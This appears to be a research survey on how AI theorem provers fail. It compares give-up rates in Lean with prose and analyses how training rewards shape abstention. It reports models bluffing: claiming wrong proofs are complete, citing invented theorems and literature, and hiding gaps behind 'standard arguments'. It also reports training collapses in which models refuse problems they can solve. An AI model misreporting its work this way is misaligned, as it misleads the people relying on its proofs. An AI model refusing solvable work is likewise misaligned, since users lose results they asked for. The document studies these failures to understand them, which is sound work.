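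The proof took 69 minutes, within the original 90-minute limit, so the obstacle had probably been the $75 budget. None of the other 99 problems cost more than $75 on the second run, and all 99 had the same result both times. Luck could have played a part in the single success at the higher budget, but it is a less likely explanation after four failures in a row at $75.

The first four attempts all left a gap in the same theorem, so someone who saw only those might well have concluded that the system could not prove it. Repeating a test under the same spending limit cannot distinguish a theorem the system cannot prove from one that costs 50% more to prove than the limit allows. A partial proof is also not always a choice, since here it appeared when the money ran out.

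### The counts side by side

| Source and model | What the count covers | Result | Share of what | Main complication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lean Meets Theoretical Computer Science*, all models | `sorry` with no tactic tried | 4.88% (8,871) | Error messages | Repeated answers; some may be copies of the question |
| Klingner and colleagues, all 14 models | `sorry`, `admit`, empty answers, failed calls | 12.8% (7,243) | Failed answers | Token limits caused many of the empty answers |
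| Same test, Claude Opus 4.7 | Same category | 26.9% | Its failed answers | Mostly placeholders, but no exact split |
| Same test, GPT-5.4 | Same category | 0.7% | Its failed answers | More proofs with unmarked gaps |
| Feng and Shi, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B | Compiled proofs that contain `sorry` | 7.8% | Theorems | Most of the theorems were probably false |
| Same test, Kimina-Prover | Same category | 0% | Theorems | Misses `sorry` in files that do not compile |
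| Xu and colleagues, several models | "Lazy failure" | No count | None | Also covers guessed theorem names |
| Vals AI, DeepSeek V4 | Runs with no submission | Roughly 80 of 100, inferred from its score | Problems | May have had no proof to submit |
| Same leaderboard, AlephProver's first run | Proof with a hole | 1 of 100 | Problems | A $75 limit caused it |

An average of these figures would have no clear meaning, because they are shares of different things. In Feng and Shi's result, for example, the same placeholders amount to 7.8% of the theorems but 52% of the proofs that compiled. Converting every figure to a share of attempts would require the number of failures for each model, which Klingner and colleagues don't report, and a way to remove the repeated answers from the Turing-machine and equation tests.

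Even with a common denominator, the average would combine a bare `sorry`, an outline with one missing step, a lost connection and a run that used all 40 turns. It would also combine provable theorems with false ones, for which stopping is the right result. The clearest finding is that, under identical prompts, the share of failures in one category was almost forty times as high for one leading model as for another, and an average would hide this difference.

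Opus 4.7's 26.9% is similar to the rate of about 25% reported for o3, but this isn't evidence of a typical rate either. Opus's figure is a share of its failures, and o3's is close to one because o3 failed in nearly every attempt on IndiMathBench. Opus proved most of its theorems, though, so placeholders made up a smaller share of its attempts than of its failures. Opus also gave up mostly by leaving placeholders in code, while the one example from o3 that Biyani and colleagues printed was a refusal in words.

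## Why a model stops instead of guessing

A model gains nothing by proving a theorem on a test and loses nothing by failing, so any incentive to stop must come from its training. Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and each update makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Refusals should become more common if they score better on average than attempts. A short calculation shows when that happens, and why it could happen in Lean but not in prose.

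### What an attempt is worth

Suppose that a correct proof scores 1, a wrong proof scores −c, and stopping scores 0. If an attempt has a chance p of being correct, its average score is

p − (1 − p)c,

which is above zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With c = 1, an attempt has to succeed more than half the time to be worthwhile. With c = 9, it has to succeed more than nine times in ten. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the same rule in reverse. They propose that a test's instructions state a confidence level t and that a mistake cost t/(1 − t) points, so that answering pays only when the chance of being right exceeds t.

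In prose, a wrong proof may also get past the grader. Let q be the chance that this happens. An attempt is then worth

p + (1 − p)(q − (1 − q)c).

The threshold is still c/(1 + c), but it now applies to the chance that the grader accepts the proof, whether or not the proof is correct.

o3 proved 1 of the 312 IndiMathBench theorems in a single turn, so p = 1/312. The values for the penalty and for q, the rate at which graders accept wrong proofs, are only illustrative, because nobody has published either for o3's training, which may not have used a penalty. In Lean, q is close to 0, and the table uses q = 0.2 for prose.

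| Penalty for a wrong proof | Value of an attempt in Lean (q = 0) | Value of an attempt in prose (q = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | +0.003 | +0.20 |
| c = 0.05 | −0.047 | +0.16 |

With the small penalty, stopping is better in Lean and bluffing is better in prose, although the chance of a correct proof is the same in both. At c = 0.05, a grader that misses about one wrong proof in 22 is enough to make bluffing in prose better than stopping. Using the same p for both columns probably understates the contrast, because o3 was likely better at prose proofs than at Lean.

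Even a much smaller penalty would make stopping the better choice in Lean. At o3's success rate, anything above 1/311 of the reward for a correct proof is enough. By this calculation, o3 should have stopped almost every time, but it stopped in only about a quarter of its attempts. With c = 0.05, its behavior would make sense only if it estimated its chance of success at more than 1 in 21 in the other three quarters. Either o3 was badly overconfident about those theorems, or this calculation explains only part of its behavior.

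### When wrong answers cost nothing

Training usually uses a pass-or-fail reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. With c = 0, an attempt is worth p + (1 − p)q, which can never be negative, so stopping never beats guessing. Kalai and colleagues prove a general version of this for any pass-or-fail grader, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports that the four benchmarks it reviews also give no credit for it.

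Training on such rewards seems to make models worse at stopping. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared six reasoning models with versions of the same models that had ordinary instruction training. Some questions lacked information needed to answer them. The reasoning models were better at answering than at declining, while the ordinary versions tended to be better at declining. This pattern came from four of the six pairs. Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute it to the reasoning training. The released versions may also differ in other ways, but the result makes o3's frequent refusals more surprising.

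A pass-or-fail reward cannot teach a model to stop, but in Lean it may leave an existing habit of stopping intact. Many developers train with an algorithm called GRPO. It samples a group of answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026, *Honesty Is a Race*). For a theorem that is far too hard, a group of eight answers might contain seven wrong proofs and one refusal. In Lean all eight score 0, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from the group. In prose, if the grader accepts a wrong proof 20% of the time, there is a 79% chance that it accepts at least one of the seven. If it does, the refusal scores below average, and training makes refusals rarer.

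This could explain a difference between Lean and prose even if training did not penalize wrong answers. But it is an inference from how the algorithm works, and OpenAI has not published the rewards it used to train o3. The explanation is also weaker if lessons from easier theorems carry over to hard ones, as they could. Some attempts at easier theorems succeed, so refusals score below average and training would discourage them.

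Even if the account is right, it explains only why refusals survive. Something else has to produce them in the first place.

### Penalties for false answers

The most direct possible explanation is a penalty for wrong answers during training, and experiments show that such a penalty makes a model decline more often. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. A correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0, and a wrong answer lost points, with a different penalty in each training run. With no penalty, the model almost never declined and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, it declined about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easier ones, and its error rate fell below 2%. With a penalty of 20, it declined every puzzle.

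A repeat of the experiment used a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition problems with short final answers. As the penalty rose from 0 to 10, wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 2.75%, correct answers fell from about 89% to about 63%, and the share of problems the model declined rose from almost nothing to 34.39%. Roughly three quarters of the new refusals therefore replaced correct answers. Refusing may still be the right choice, because with a penalty of 10 an answer is worth giving only if it has more than about a 91% chance of being correct. A model should therefore decline a problem that it solves 80% of the time.

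Other experiments produced refusals that the payoffs can't justify. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. It initially got 70% right, so the break-even penalty was about 2.3. With a penalty of about 2.9, the model kept answering, which they attribute to its accuracy improving in time. With a penalty of about 9, both runs ended with the model answering at most 3% of the problems. At that penalty, a model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 90%, which should be true of far more than 3% of easy arithmetic problems.

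Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how this kind of collapse can happen:

1. If answering every question would lose points on average, the first updates push the model toward declining.
2. The model's tendency to answer depends partly on parameters that all questions share, so it also falls on questions the model can solve.
3. Once the model rarely answers, training contains few examples in which an answer earns points, and the pressure to resume answering fades.
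4. Developers usually add a term that holds the model close to its original behavior, but the pull of this term fades at the same rate.

The average score rises toward zero throughout, so the training curve looks like steady improvement. But when Che and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model, refusals spread within ten training steps to questions it could demonstrably still solve. They also show that the size of the penalty can have no effect. GRPO often divides scores by their spread within the group. If only one answer in a group is an actual attempt, this division leaves only whether it was right or wrong. A penalty of 4.5, which should make the model answer only above an 82% chance of success, then acts like a penalty of 1, with a threshold of 50%.

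If a penalty caused o3's refusals, o3 could therefore have given up on theorems it was able to prove. The penalty should also cause refusals outside Lean, wherever graders reliably catch mistakes. The experiments do not show that OpenAI used such a penalty, and they tested models that were probably far smaller than o3, on questions with short answers.

Stating a penalty in the prompt has much less effect than training with one. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer and score 0 for declining. Even at 100 points, the models typically declined less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also took the IndiMathBench tests, was among the models least affected by the penalty. o3's prompt mentioned no penalty, so its refusals probably came from a habit learned in training rather than from a calculation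 about the test's scoring.

### Rewards for admitting failure

Developers can give a positive score for "I don't know" instead of penalizing wrong answers. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and a refusal s, an attempt has a higher expected score than a refusal only when p, the probability of answering correctly, is greater than s. In Lean, where p may be close to 0, a tiny s would be enough to make refusal the better choice.

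Rewards of this kind can also make a model decline much more often than the arithmetic suggests. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), a model earned 1 for a solution that passed its tests, 0 for one that failed and 0.1 for declining. To maximize its expected reward, it should have attempted any task it had more than a 10% chance of solving, but it learned to decline 97.5% of the tasks and solved 1.5%.

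In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained IBM's 2-billion-parameter Granite model on MATH. They scored 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining in small steps. The table shows some of their results, next to the chance of success above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

| Score for "I don't know" | Break-even chance of success | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
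|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.95 | 2.5% | 25.2% | 69.4% | 5.4% |
| −0.75 | 12.5% | 29.0% | 58.6% | 12.4% |
| −0.50 | 25% | 21.3% | 33.7% | 44.4% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 8.6% | 10.1% | 81.2% |
| 0.00 | 50% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 96.1% |
| 0.10 | 55% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 98.0% |

The model refuses more often as the reward for refusing rises, as the payoff model predicts. But it does not get steadily better at choosing which problems to answer. Among the problems it still attempted, it got 46% right when a refusal scored −0.25 and only 30% right when a refusal scored 0.10. There are too few remaining answers to conclude much, but they don't appear to be the ones the model was surest of.

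Before this reinforcement learning, Jha and colleagues had trained the model on examples that gave "I don't know" as the answer to questions it had originally got wrong. This step was essential on MATH, where the model never declined when they skipped it and used a score of −0.25. The original model had said "I don't know" on only 0.03% of the problems, so there was almost nothing for the reward to reinforce. A reward can make refusals more common only if the model already produces some, so o3 must have learned to produce some another way, perhaps from its training text or from examples written by people.

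Training can also produce refusals without rewarding them directly. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tests rewards meant to make a model's stated confidence match its accuracy. Before this training, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters declined 3% of its mathematics problems. It declined 98.8% after training with one standard confidence score, the Brier score, and 99.9% with another, the logarithmic score. A third scheme left refusals below 1%. Refusals probably rose under the first two because a model that gives no answer and reports zero confidence always has a stated confidence that matches its accuracy. Like o3 in its printed refusal, the model gave no answer but rarely claimed that the problems were unanswerable.

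The details of a reward determine which kind of stopping a model learns. *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives up to 1 point for "I don't know" on questions that have no answer, but deducts a point for it on solvable ones, where a wrong answer is not penalized. A model trained this way should learn to spot defective questions and to guess on hard ones. This reward would not have encouraged o3's refusal, which concerned a true theorem and did not suggest that anything was wrong with it. *TIAR* (2026) does nearly the opposite, scoring a refusal by how often the model's own attempts succeed, from −1 if they all succeed to 1 if they all fail. If this reward were applied to Lean, refusing a theorem the model never proves would score as much as proving it.

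The published example closest to proof writing is *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model to write a prose proof and then grade it. A second model, the verifier, judged both the proof and the self-assessment, which counted for 76% and 24% of the reward respectively. A model that writes a worthless proof gets a reward of 0.24 if it accurately describes what is wrong and 0 if it calls the proof correct. Leaving aside the middle grade for minor errors, claiming success gives a higher expected reward than admitting failure only if the proof is more likely right than wrong.

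Shao and colleagues introduced this reward because their model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. After training, the model typically identified the real problems in the proofs it could not complete. The training also improved the proofs and the verifier, so the self-assessment reward may not explain all of this change. But it shows that developers can reward a model for admitting failure in prose proofs as well as in Lean, which reduces the advantage of bluffing. The model still has to submit a proof to receive any reward, so this method does not teach it to stop.

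### Costs on length

Developers sometimes deduct points for long answers to save computing time, which can make stopping worthwhile even if nobody penalizes errors. Tsvilodub and colleagues deducted 0.0001 per token above a minimum length. If an attempt takes 500 more of these tokens than refusing does, the extra deduction is 0.05, the same as the illustrative penalty for a wrong proof. The attempt is then worth about −0.047 in Lean and +0.15 in prose. These values are almost the same as before, so we can't tell from the contrast between Lean and prose which of the two penalties was responsible.

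Their experiment doesn't separate the causes either. They trained four models on a mixture of complete questions and questions with missing information, and counted declining as the correct response to the incomplete ones. All three rewards they tried made the models decline incomplete questions more often. The length penalty cut the average reasoning on those questions from 1,261 tokens to 243, but lowered accuracy on the complete questions by nine percentage points. The reward for accuracy alone barely shortened the reasoning, to 1,170 tokens, and lowered accuracy on the complete questions by only two points. Models can therefore learn to decline without a length penalty.

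Before this training, the models often detected that information was missing within the first quarter of their reasoning but continued anyway. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) adds a special token that ends the reasoning immediately and earns a fixed reward. Training therefore favors stopping when the expected reward for continuing is lower than the reward for quitting.

If a length penalty explained o3's refusals, o3 would refuse more often when the Lean proof is long, even if the idea behind it is simple. The 2001 equation fits this explanation poorly, because its Lean proof is short once the prover has the family of triples. A length penalty could still have made o3 search less.

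### Effort settings and token limits

In its printed refusal, o3 mentioned a time limit, although the prompt set none. It may have stopped early because it was running at medium effort. If so, a higher setting should turn some refusals into proofs. Biyani and colleagues used the high setting only when o3 translated problems and did not compare settings on the proofs.

A token limit probably did not cut off o3's attempt. A model that hits a hard limit stops mid-work or returns nothing, but o3 explained itself and filled in both parts of the required format. It could instead have learned to finish before a limit. The training that Mohamadi and colleagues ran shows how that could happen. A model lost half as many points for running past 4,096 tokens as for a wrong answer, and none for answering "I don't know". When the penalty for a wrong answer was 10 points, a model that was running out of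 room could avoid losing 5 by declining. Hard puzzles usually need longer reasoning, so some of the refusals that looked like caution about them may have been a response to the token limit.

A larger budget helps some models finish a proof. Shao and colleagues found that on hard olympiad problems their model often detected that its proof was wrong but could not repair every fault within 128,000 tokens. The proofs improved substantially when the model could start again from its previous attempt, for up to eight rounds in total. AlephProver likewise proved its missing theorem in Lean once its budget rose above $75. Neither result involves a written refusal, though, and o3's phrase about time may just be a common human excuse learned from its training text.

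### The prompt and the ban on `sorry`

Banning `sorry` removes the easiest way to submit an unfinished proof. A model could then write a refusal where it would have left a placeholder, without stopping any more or less often. Klingner and colleagues did not ban `sorry` in their tests, and Claude Opus 4.7 left many placeholders. o3's single-turn prompt had no outright ban either, but it told the model to replace the `sorry` with the "actual complete mathematical proof". This instruction nearly rules out an outline with gaps, which may be why o3 wrote a refusal instead.

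The prompt is less likely to explain why o3 stopped at all, since it called for a best attempt and never mentioned declining. Even explicit permission to decline has had little effect on other models. Jha and colleagues told the original Granite model to answer only if certain, and it still answered nearly every MATH problem, getting 54% wrong. Models on ProofBench are told that an imperfect submission is better than none, yet DeepSeek V4 submitted nothing for most problems.

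Still, the prompt may have contributed, since o3 apparently did not refuse in the *FATE* tests, where the prompt and the problems were different. An easy way to check would be to give o3 the IndiMathBench theorems with a few versions of the prompt.

### Unfinished proofs in the training data

Language models first learn by predicting text, and public Lean projects contain many proofs that end in `sorry`. A model that imitates this text will sometimes write `sorry` where a human would have left a gap. It can do this without estimating its own ability. Kalai and colleagues include the same effect in their mathematical analysis of this first stage of training. If some of the training text answers a question and some says "I don't know", a model that fits the text well reproduces both.

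If models leave placeholders because they imitate humans, placeholders should already be common before reinforcement learning and should appear mostly at the kinds of steps that humans leave open. The bare placeholders in *Lean Meets Theoretical Computer Science* may be examples of this imitation, unless the models copied them from the prompt. They are unlikely to be technical faults, because the researchers repeated any attempt that ended in a timeout, a memory failure or a connection error.

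Imitation is a weaker explanation for o3, whose one printed refusal was in English and contained no Lean. But human writing about mathematics also includes many admissions of failure, and o3 could have learned its wording from these. They could also have led it to refuse occasionally, which would have given a later reward some refusals to reinforce. No published experiment has removed unfinished proofs from a model's training data and counted how often the model then gives up.

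### Developers' written rules

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, including defaults on honesty and factuality, and OpenAI keeps adjusting its models to follow it more closely (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). A rule favoring honesty would discourage presenting a broken proof as finished. It would not favor a refusal over a partial proof with its gaps clearly marked, which is just as honest and more useful to someone trying to finish the proof.

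The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) separates fixed rules from defaults that users and developers can override. If admitting failure were only a default, a prompt that requires a submission might make the model less likely to admit it.

Written rules are evidence of what a developer wants, but a trained model may not follow them. Later results also suggest that company-wide rules don't fully explain o3's behavior. In tests by Klingner and colleagues, placeholders and empty answers made up only 0.7% of the failures of GPT-5.4, another OpenAI model. These tests used different prompts and problems from IndiMathBench, but if a shared rule had been the main cause, o3 and GPT-5.4 should have behaved more alike.

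### Finding the cause

No study has isolated the cause of o3's refusals. The experiments show that penalties and rewards can make refusals more common, but they tested models with up to about 8 billion parameters, mostly on questions with short answers, so applying the result to o3 is an inference. The most plausible explanation is that o3 learned to admit failure from examples or rewards unrelated to Lean, and kept doing so in Lean because bluffing there almost never worked. This would explain why o3 refused without being invited to, but not why it refused only a quarter of the time, unless it often misjudged its chances of success.

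Researchers could test this account on an open model with released versions from several stages of training by giving each version the same theorems and counting the refusals. If refusals were already common before reinforcement learning, they would probably have come from the training text or the human-written examples. Researchers could then continue training one of those versions with different rewards, for instance with and without a small penalty for rejected proofs, while keeping the token limit and the prompt the same. With o3, outside researchers can change only the prompt and the effort setting, so they could rule out those two causes but not tell the training causes apart.

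## What models do when they cannot solve an informal problem

In early 2025, reasoning models that failed to prove an olympiad problem in prose almost always presented a wrong proof as correct. The contrast with Lean is based largely on that finding, which no longer holds for every system. By 2026, some systems that work entirely in prose returned nothing when they had no proof, or labeled their proof as partial, but leading models used on their own still presented wrong proofs as correct.

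### The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest for high school students in which every problem requires a full proof. They ran the first tests within hours of the problems' release, so those models could not have seen the solutions in training. Each model tried each problem four times. The prompt asked for a thorough answer with every step of the proof, and gave no instructions for what to do if the model could not find one.

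Four judges with national-team experience graded the solutions, with two judges per problem. Each of the six problems was worth up to 7 points, with partial credit, so the maximum total was 42.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, covered six models, and none scored above 5%. Davis and Marcus, in *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*, quote the paper's main observation that human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, while all the models "consistently claimed to have solved the problems".

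The current version covers eleven models. The May 2025 release of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 12.6 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0. The other seven averaged 2.0 or less. Petrov and colleagues now write that the models "almost always" claimed success. The exceptions they name are two of o3's four attempts at problem 2, which asks for a proof that a certain kind of polynomial has a non-real root. In both, o3 wrote that it could not produce a rigorous solution.

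o3, the model best known for giving up in Lean, also gave up on informal proofs, though perhaps less often. Its average scores allow at most four complete solutions in 24 attempts, so at least 20 attempts failed. If it conceded only twice, it conceded in at most 10% of its failures, compared with roughly 25% on IndiMathBench. But a model that concedes in 25% of its failures would still concede two or fewer times in 20 failures about 9% of the time. The problems also differed, and o3 ran at high effort on the USAMO but medium effort in Lean. These two tests therefore give only weak evidence that Lean made o3 stop more often.

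When Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled, by contrast, it often cited theorems that the judges could not find, and it did so in all four attempts at problem 6. Lean would have rejected these citations automatically, but here the judges had to look them up.

### Lucky answers and plausible proofs

Many mathematics tests check only the final answer, which a model can get right without a proof. Suppose the problem is to find the largest value of xy + yz + zx when x, y and z are non-negative and add up to 3. Guessing that all three should equal 1 gives 3, which is correct. If the expression is x²y + y²z + z²x instead, the same guess again gives 3, but the largest value is 4, at x = 2, y = 1 and z = 0. The first guess gets full marks, while the second gets none. A blank answer also gets no marks, so guessing can't lower the model's score.

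In case studies, Sun, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning*, found that models sometimes reached an answer by a heuristic guess, without a rigorous argument. The models were working on OlymMATH, the paper's set of olympiad problems. A program checks the numerical answers to 200 of the problems. On the harder half of these, in English, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 58.4% right, o3-mini 31.2% and DeepSeek-R1 19.5%. The case studies do not establish how often models guessed, but some of the correct answers were probably guesses.

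Training models to produce a final answer can also distort their proofs. On a USAMO problem that asks for all values of k with a certain property, the model QwQ correctly worked out that every even number qualifies, but then gave only 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a model for putting one answer in a box.

A proof test removes the reward for a lucky answer, but a wrong proof can still score if the grader misses the mistake. Even a perfect grader that gives partial credit does not reward honesty, because a partial proof earns the same points whether or not the model admits the gap. With a weaker grader, a model can score higher by hiding the gap. When Petrov and colleagues had o3-mini mark the USAMO solutions using a marking scheme and a correct solution for comparison, it gave QwQ an average of 23.8 points out of 42, while human judges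 had given 1.2. Training with such a grader would heavily reward bluffing.

*Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines the errors in failed proofs. The researchers gave ten models 200 problems, from junior high school to undergraduate level, with no instructions beyond the problem. Each model had one attempt at each problem, and a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro judged all the proofs, including its own. Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 59.0% and 59.5%, while o3 scored 32.5% and o1 scored 14%.

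Four kinds of fault dominated for every model:

- steps that break the rules of logic or algebra
- assumptions that the problem does not grant
- vague claims in place of an argument
- missing parts of the proof

The mix of faults hardly changed with the difficulty of the problem. Asking the models to check their work for these faults helped little. The best of three such prompts raised o4-mini's score from 21% to 24.5% and the May version of DeepSeek-R1's from 37% to 37.5%.

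The study shows how prose proofs go wrong, but it does not measure bluffing because it has no separate category for admissions of failure. Its "incomplete proof" category covers both proofs that silently omit a case and proofs that the model openly leaves unfinished. Guo and colleagues published the paper at a conference in July 2026 but tested models from 2025 or earlier.

### Systems that return no solution

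The first prominent exception came in July 2025, at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where an experimental OpenAI model wrote prose proofs of five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI's Noam Brown told The Decoder that the model gave "no answer" on problem 6. The summary of a Sequoia Capital podcast with Brown and other team members, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, also reports that the model admitted it could not solve the problem. The team had trained it with general reinforcement learning on hard-to-check tasks, without formal verification tools such as Lean, so a model can learn to give up on a proof problem without them.

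In Brown's second example, a sceptical correspondent had sent him the same unsolved problem after each release of a reasoning model. Earlier models had returned wrong solutions. The new model still could not solve the problem but recognized that it could not.

Both examples come from the developers, and neither shows how often the behavior occurs. Problem 6 may also have been unusually easy to give up on. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) describes it as much harder than anything an AI system had solved before, and the other five as no harder than problems that systems could already solve. The contest therefore did not test the model on a borderline problem, where a wrong proof can look convincing.

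Google DeepMind's Aletheia provides actual counts. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, describe it as a research agent with three parts, all running on Gemini and all working in prose:

1. A generator drafts a solution.
2. A verifier looks for flaws.
3. A reviser repairs the draft and sends it back to the verifier.

The loop ends when the verifier approves a solution or the attempts reach a preset limit. In the second case Aletheia returns no solution.

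The design grew out of the observation that Gemini could find flaws it had missed while writing a proof if it saw the finished proof without its earlier reasoning. Feng and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded the model for guessing or bluffing. They also suggest that a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is.

Aletheia returned solutions to 29 of 30 olympiad-style problems, with an accuracy of 98.3%. It returned solutions to fewer than 60% of a set of PhD-level exercises, and more than 82% of those solutions were correct.

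Aletheia also attempted First Proof, a set of ten research questions that mathematicians had solved but not yet published. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Aletheia with different Gemini models. Both returned candidate proofs for the same six problems and nothing for the other four. For each of the six, most of the experts consulted judged at least one candidate correct, though two of seven disagreed on problem 8. Three of the twelve candidates failed: one had a critical flaw, one was inadequate, and one was based on a misreading of the question.

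For some of the empty results, Aletheia returned "No solution found", and for others it ran out of time. Feng and colleagues count both together. On problem 3, one version of Aletheia did submit a solution, but a separate final check, also run on Gemini, marked it wrong and removed it. Aletheia's own verifier had apparently approved a bad proof. InfoQ (2026) reported that Aletheia returned nothing on these four problems "rather than hallucinating a convincing but flawed answer", which is therefore not quite right for problem 3.

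An earlier run on open problems went much worse. According to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, Aletheia offered solutions to 212 of 700 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mathematicians could judge 200 of these and found 137 wrong. The other 63 were correct under some reading of the problem, but only 13 of them were correct under the intended one.

The same verifier could produce good results on easier problems and bad results on harder ones. Suppose it passes every correct proof and a quarter of the wrong ones. If the generator is right on 90 of 100 contest problems, the system returns about 92 proofs, 97% of them correct. If it is right on 10 of 100 open problems, the system returns about 32 proofs, only 31% of them correct. Aletheia's results look much like this, although they come from different versions. So if the problems are hard enough, a system that gives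 up on most of those it cannot solve may still return mostly wrong answers.

### One model with and without extra checking

A second First Proof test in mid-2026 allows a comparison between a model used alone and the same model inside a larger system. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four systems on ten new research problems. At least two expert referees judged each proof without knowing which system wrote it.

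One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, queried once per problem. The others were harnesses, programs that call models many times to draft and check a proof. Two of them, ProofCouncil and UCLA's Moonshot, relied mainly on the same OpenAI model. Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Of the 39 submissions, 22 needed major revisions or were rejected. For some of these failed proofs, the published summaries of the referees' reports indicate whether the model openly acknowledged a gap.

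| System | Failed submissions | Failures with an acknowledged gap |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone | 5 | 0 |
| ProofCouncil | 3 | 1 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 5 | 1 |
| Princeton Momus | 9 | 3 |

These are minimum counts, since a summary may leave out an admission. The Momus figure is especially unreliable. Its developers report that a fault corrupted at least four calls and that the controlling program inserted disclaimers into some outputs, so some of the three apparent admissions may not have come from the model. One of the three also appears in a text that mostly reads like a complete solution.

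Problem 4, in geometry, gives the clearest comparison. ProofCouncil made some real progress and stated plainly that it had not proved the main result. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own derived the result in a few steps from a theorem that was essentially the problem itself. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem. On problem 5, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof that depended on a misquoted result, while Moonshot stated that it had not proved uniqueness, the hard part.

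The underlying model could therefore contribute to an honest answer, at least when a program made it do more work. On problem 4, ProofCouncil cost $951, compared with $10 for the single query. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports average costs over the whole test of about $350 per problem for ProofCouncil and $12 for the single query.

Extra checking did not remove bluffing, however. On problem 8, ProofCouncil claimed that a crucial fact was already in the literature and cited two sources, but one covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant.

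The referees for Abouzaid and colleagues repeatedly saw systems write out the routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest one, often by appealing to "standard arguments". *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026), a much smaller audit, found that all eight proofs it examined failed because of an unjustified premise. The partial Lean proofs described earlier have their gaps in the same kind of place, but `sorry` marks them.

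### False theorems and unanswerable questions

A false theorem makes bluffing easier to detect, because any claimed proof must be wrong. *BrokenMath* (2025) changes competition theorems into plausible false ones, checked by a human expert, and asks models to prove them. None of the several methods tested in the paper completely stopped models from going along with the false claims.

BrokenArXiv, a test in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), gives models false statements to prove, made by altering claims from recent research papers. A model scores zero if it claims to have proved the statement. Admitting that the proof is incomplete has its own scoring category, even if the model never notices that the statement is false. This makes the test more useful here than one that records only right and wrong answers.

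*QEDBENCH* (2026), a test on university-level proofs, included two problems that turned out to be false. One concerned minimum spanning trees, the sets of links that connect every point in a network with the smallest total weight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 "proved" the false part using invented facts. GPT-5 Pro identified the statement as false, but then "proved" a different false statement.

On the other problem, in algebra, a research version of o3 offered an invalid proof of a statement that nobody could prove. The proof treated the polynomials in two variables as a principal ideal domain, a ring in which every ideal has a single generator, but a standard textbook example shows that they do not form one. This model is related to the one that declined the 2001 olympiad equation in Lean, but here, working in prose, it did not decline.

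Questions with missing information test something slightly different, because the difficulty lies in the question rather than the mathematics. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some of its mathematics questions are ordinary word problems with everything before the final question deleted. A model should point out that it cannot answer them.

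To see what reasoning training does, they compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models those were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less often on average when they should have, and the drop also appeared in mathematics and science. For s1.1, one of the two, a longer reasoning budget raised accuracy on answerable questions but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. Tülu, another model, which has public versions from each stage of training, abstained less after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This agrees with the comparison by Tsvilodub and colleagues, and with the earlier argument that pass-or-fail rewards favour guessing.

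The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working but gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

A system prompt describing when to abstain helped in Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, whereas a short permission to decline did almost nothing for the small model that Jha and colleagues trained. The added detail may explain the difference, but the models and questions also differed.

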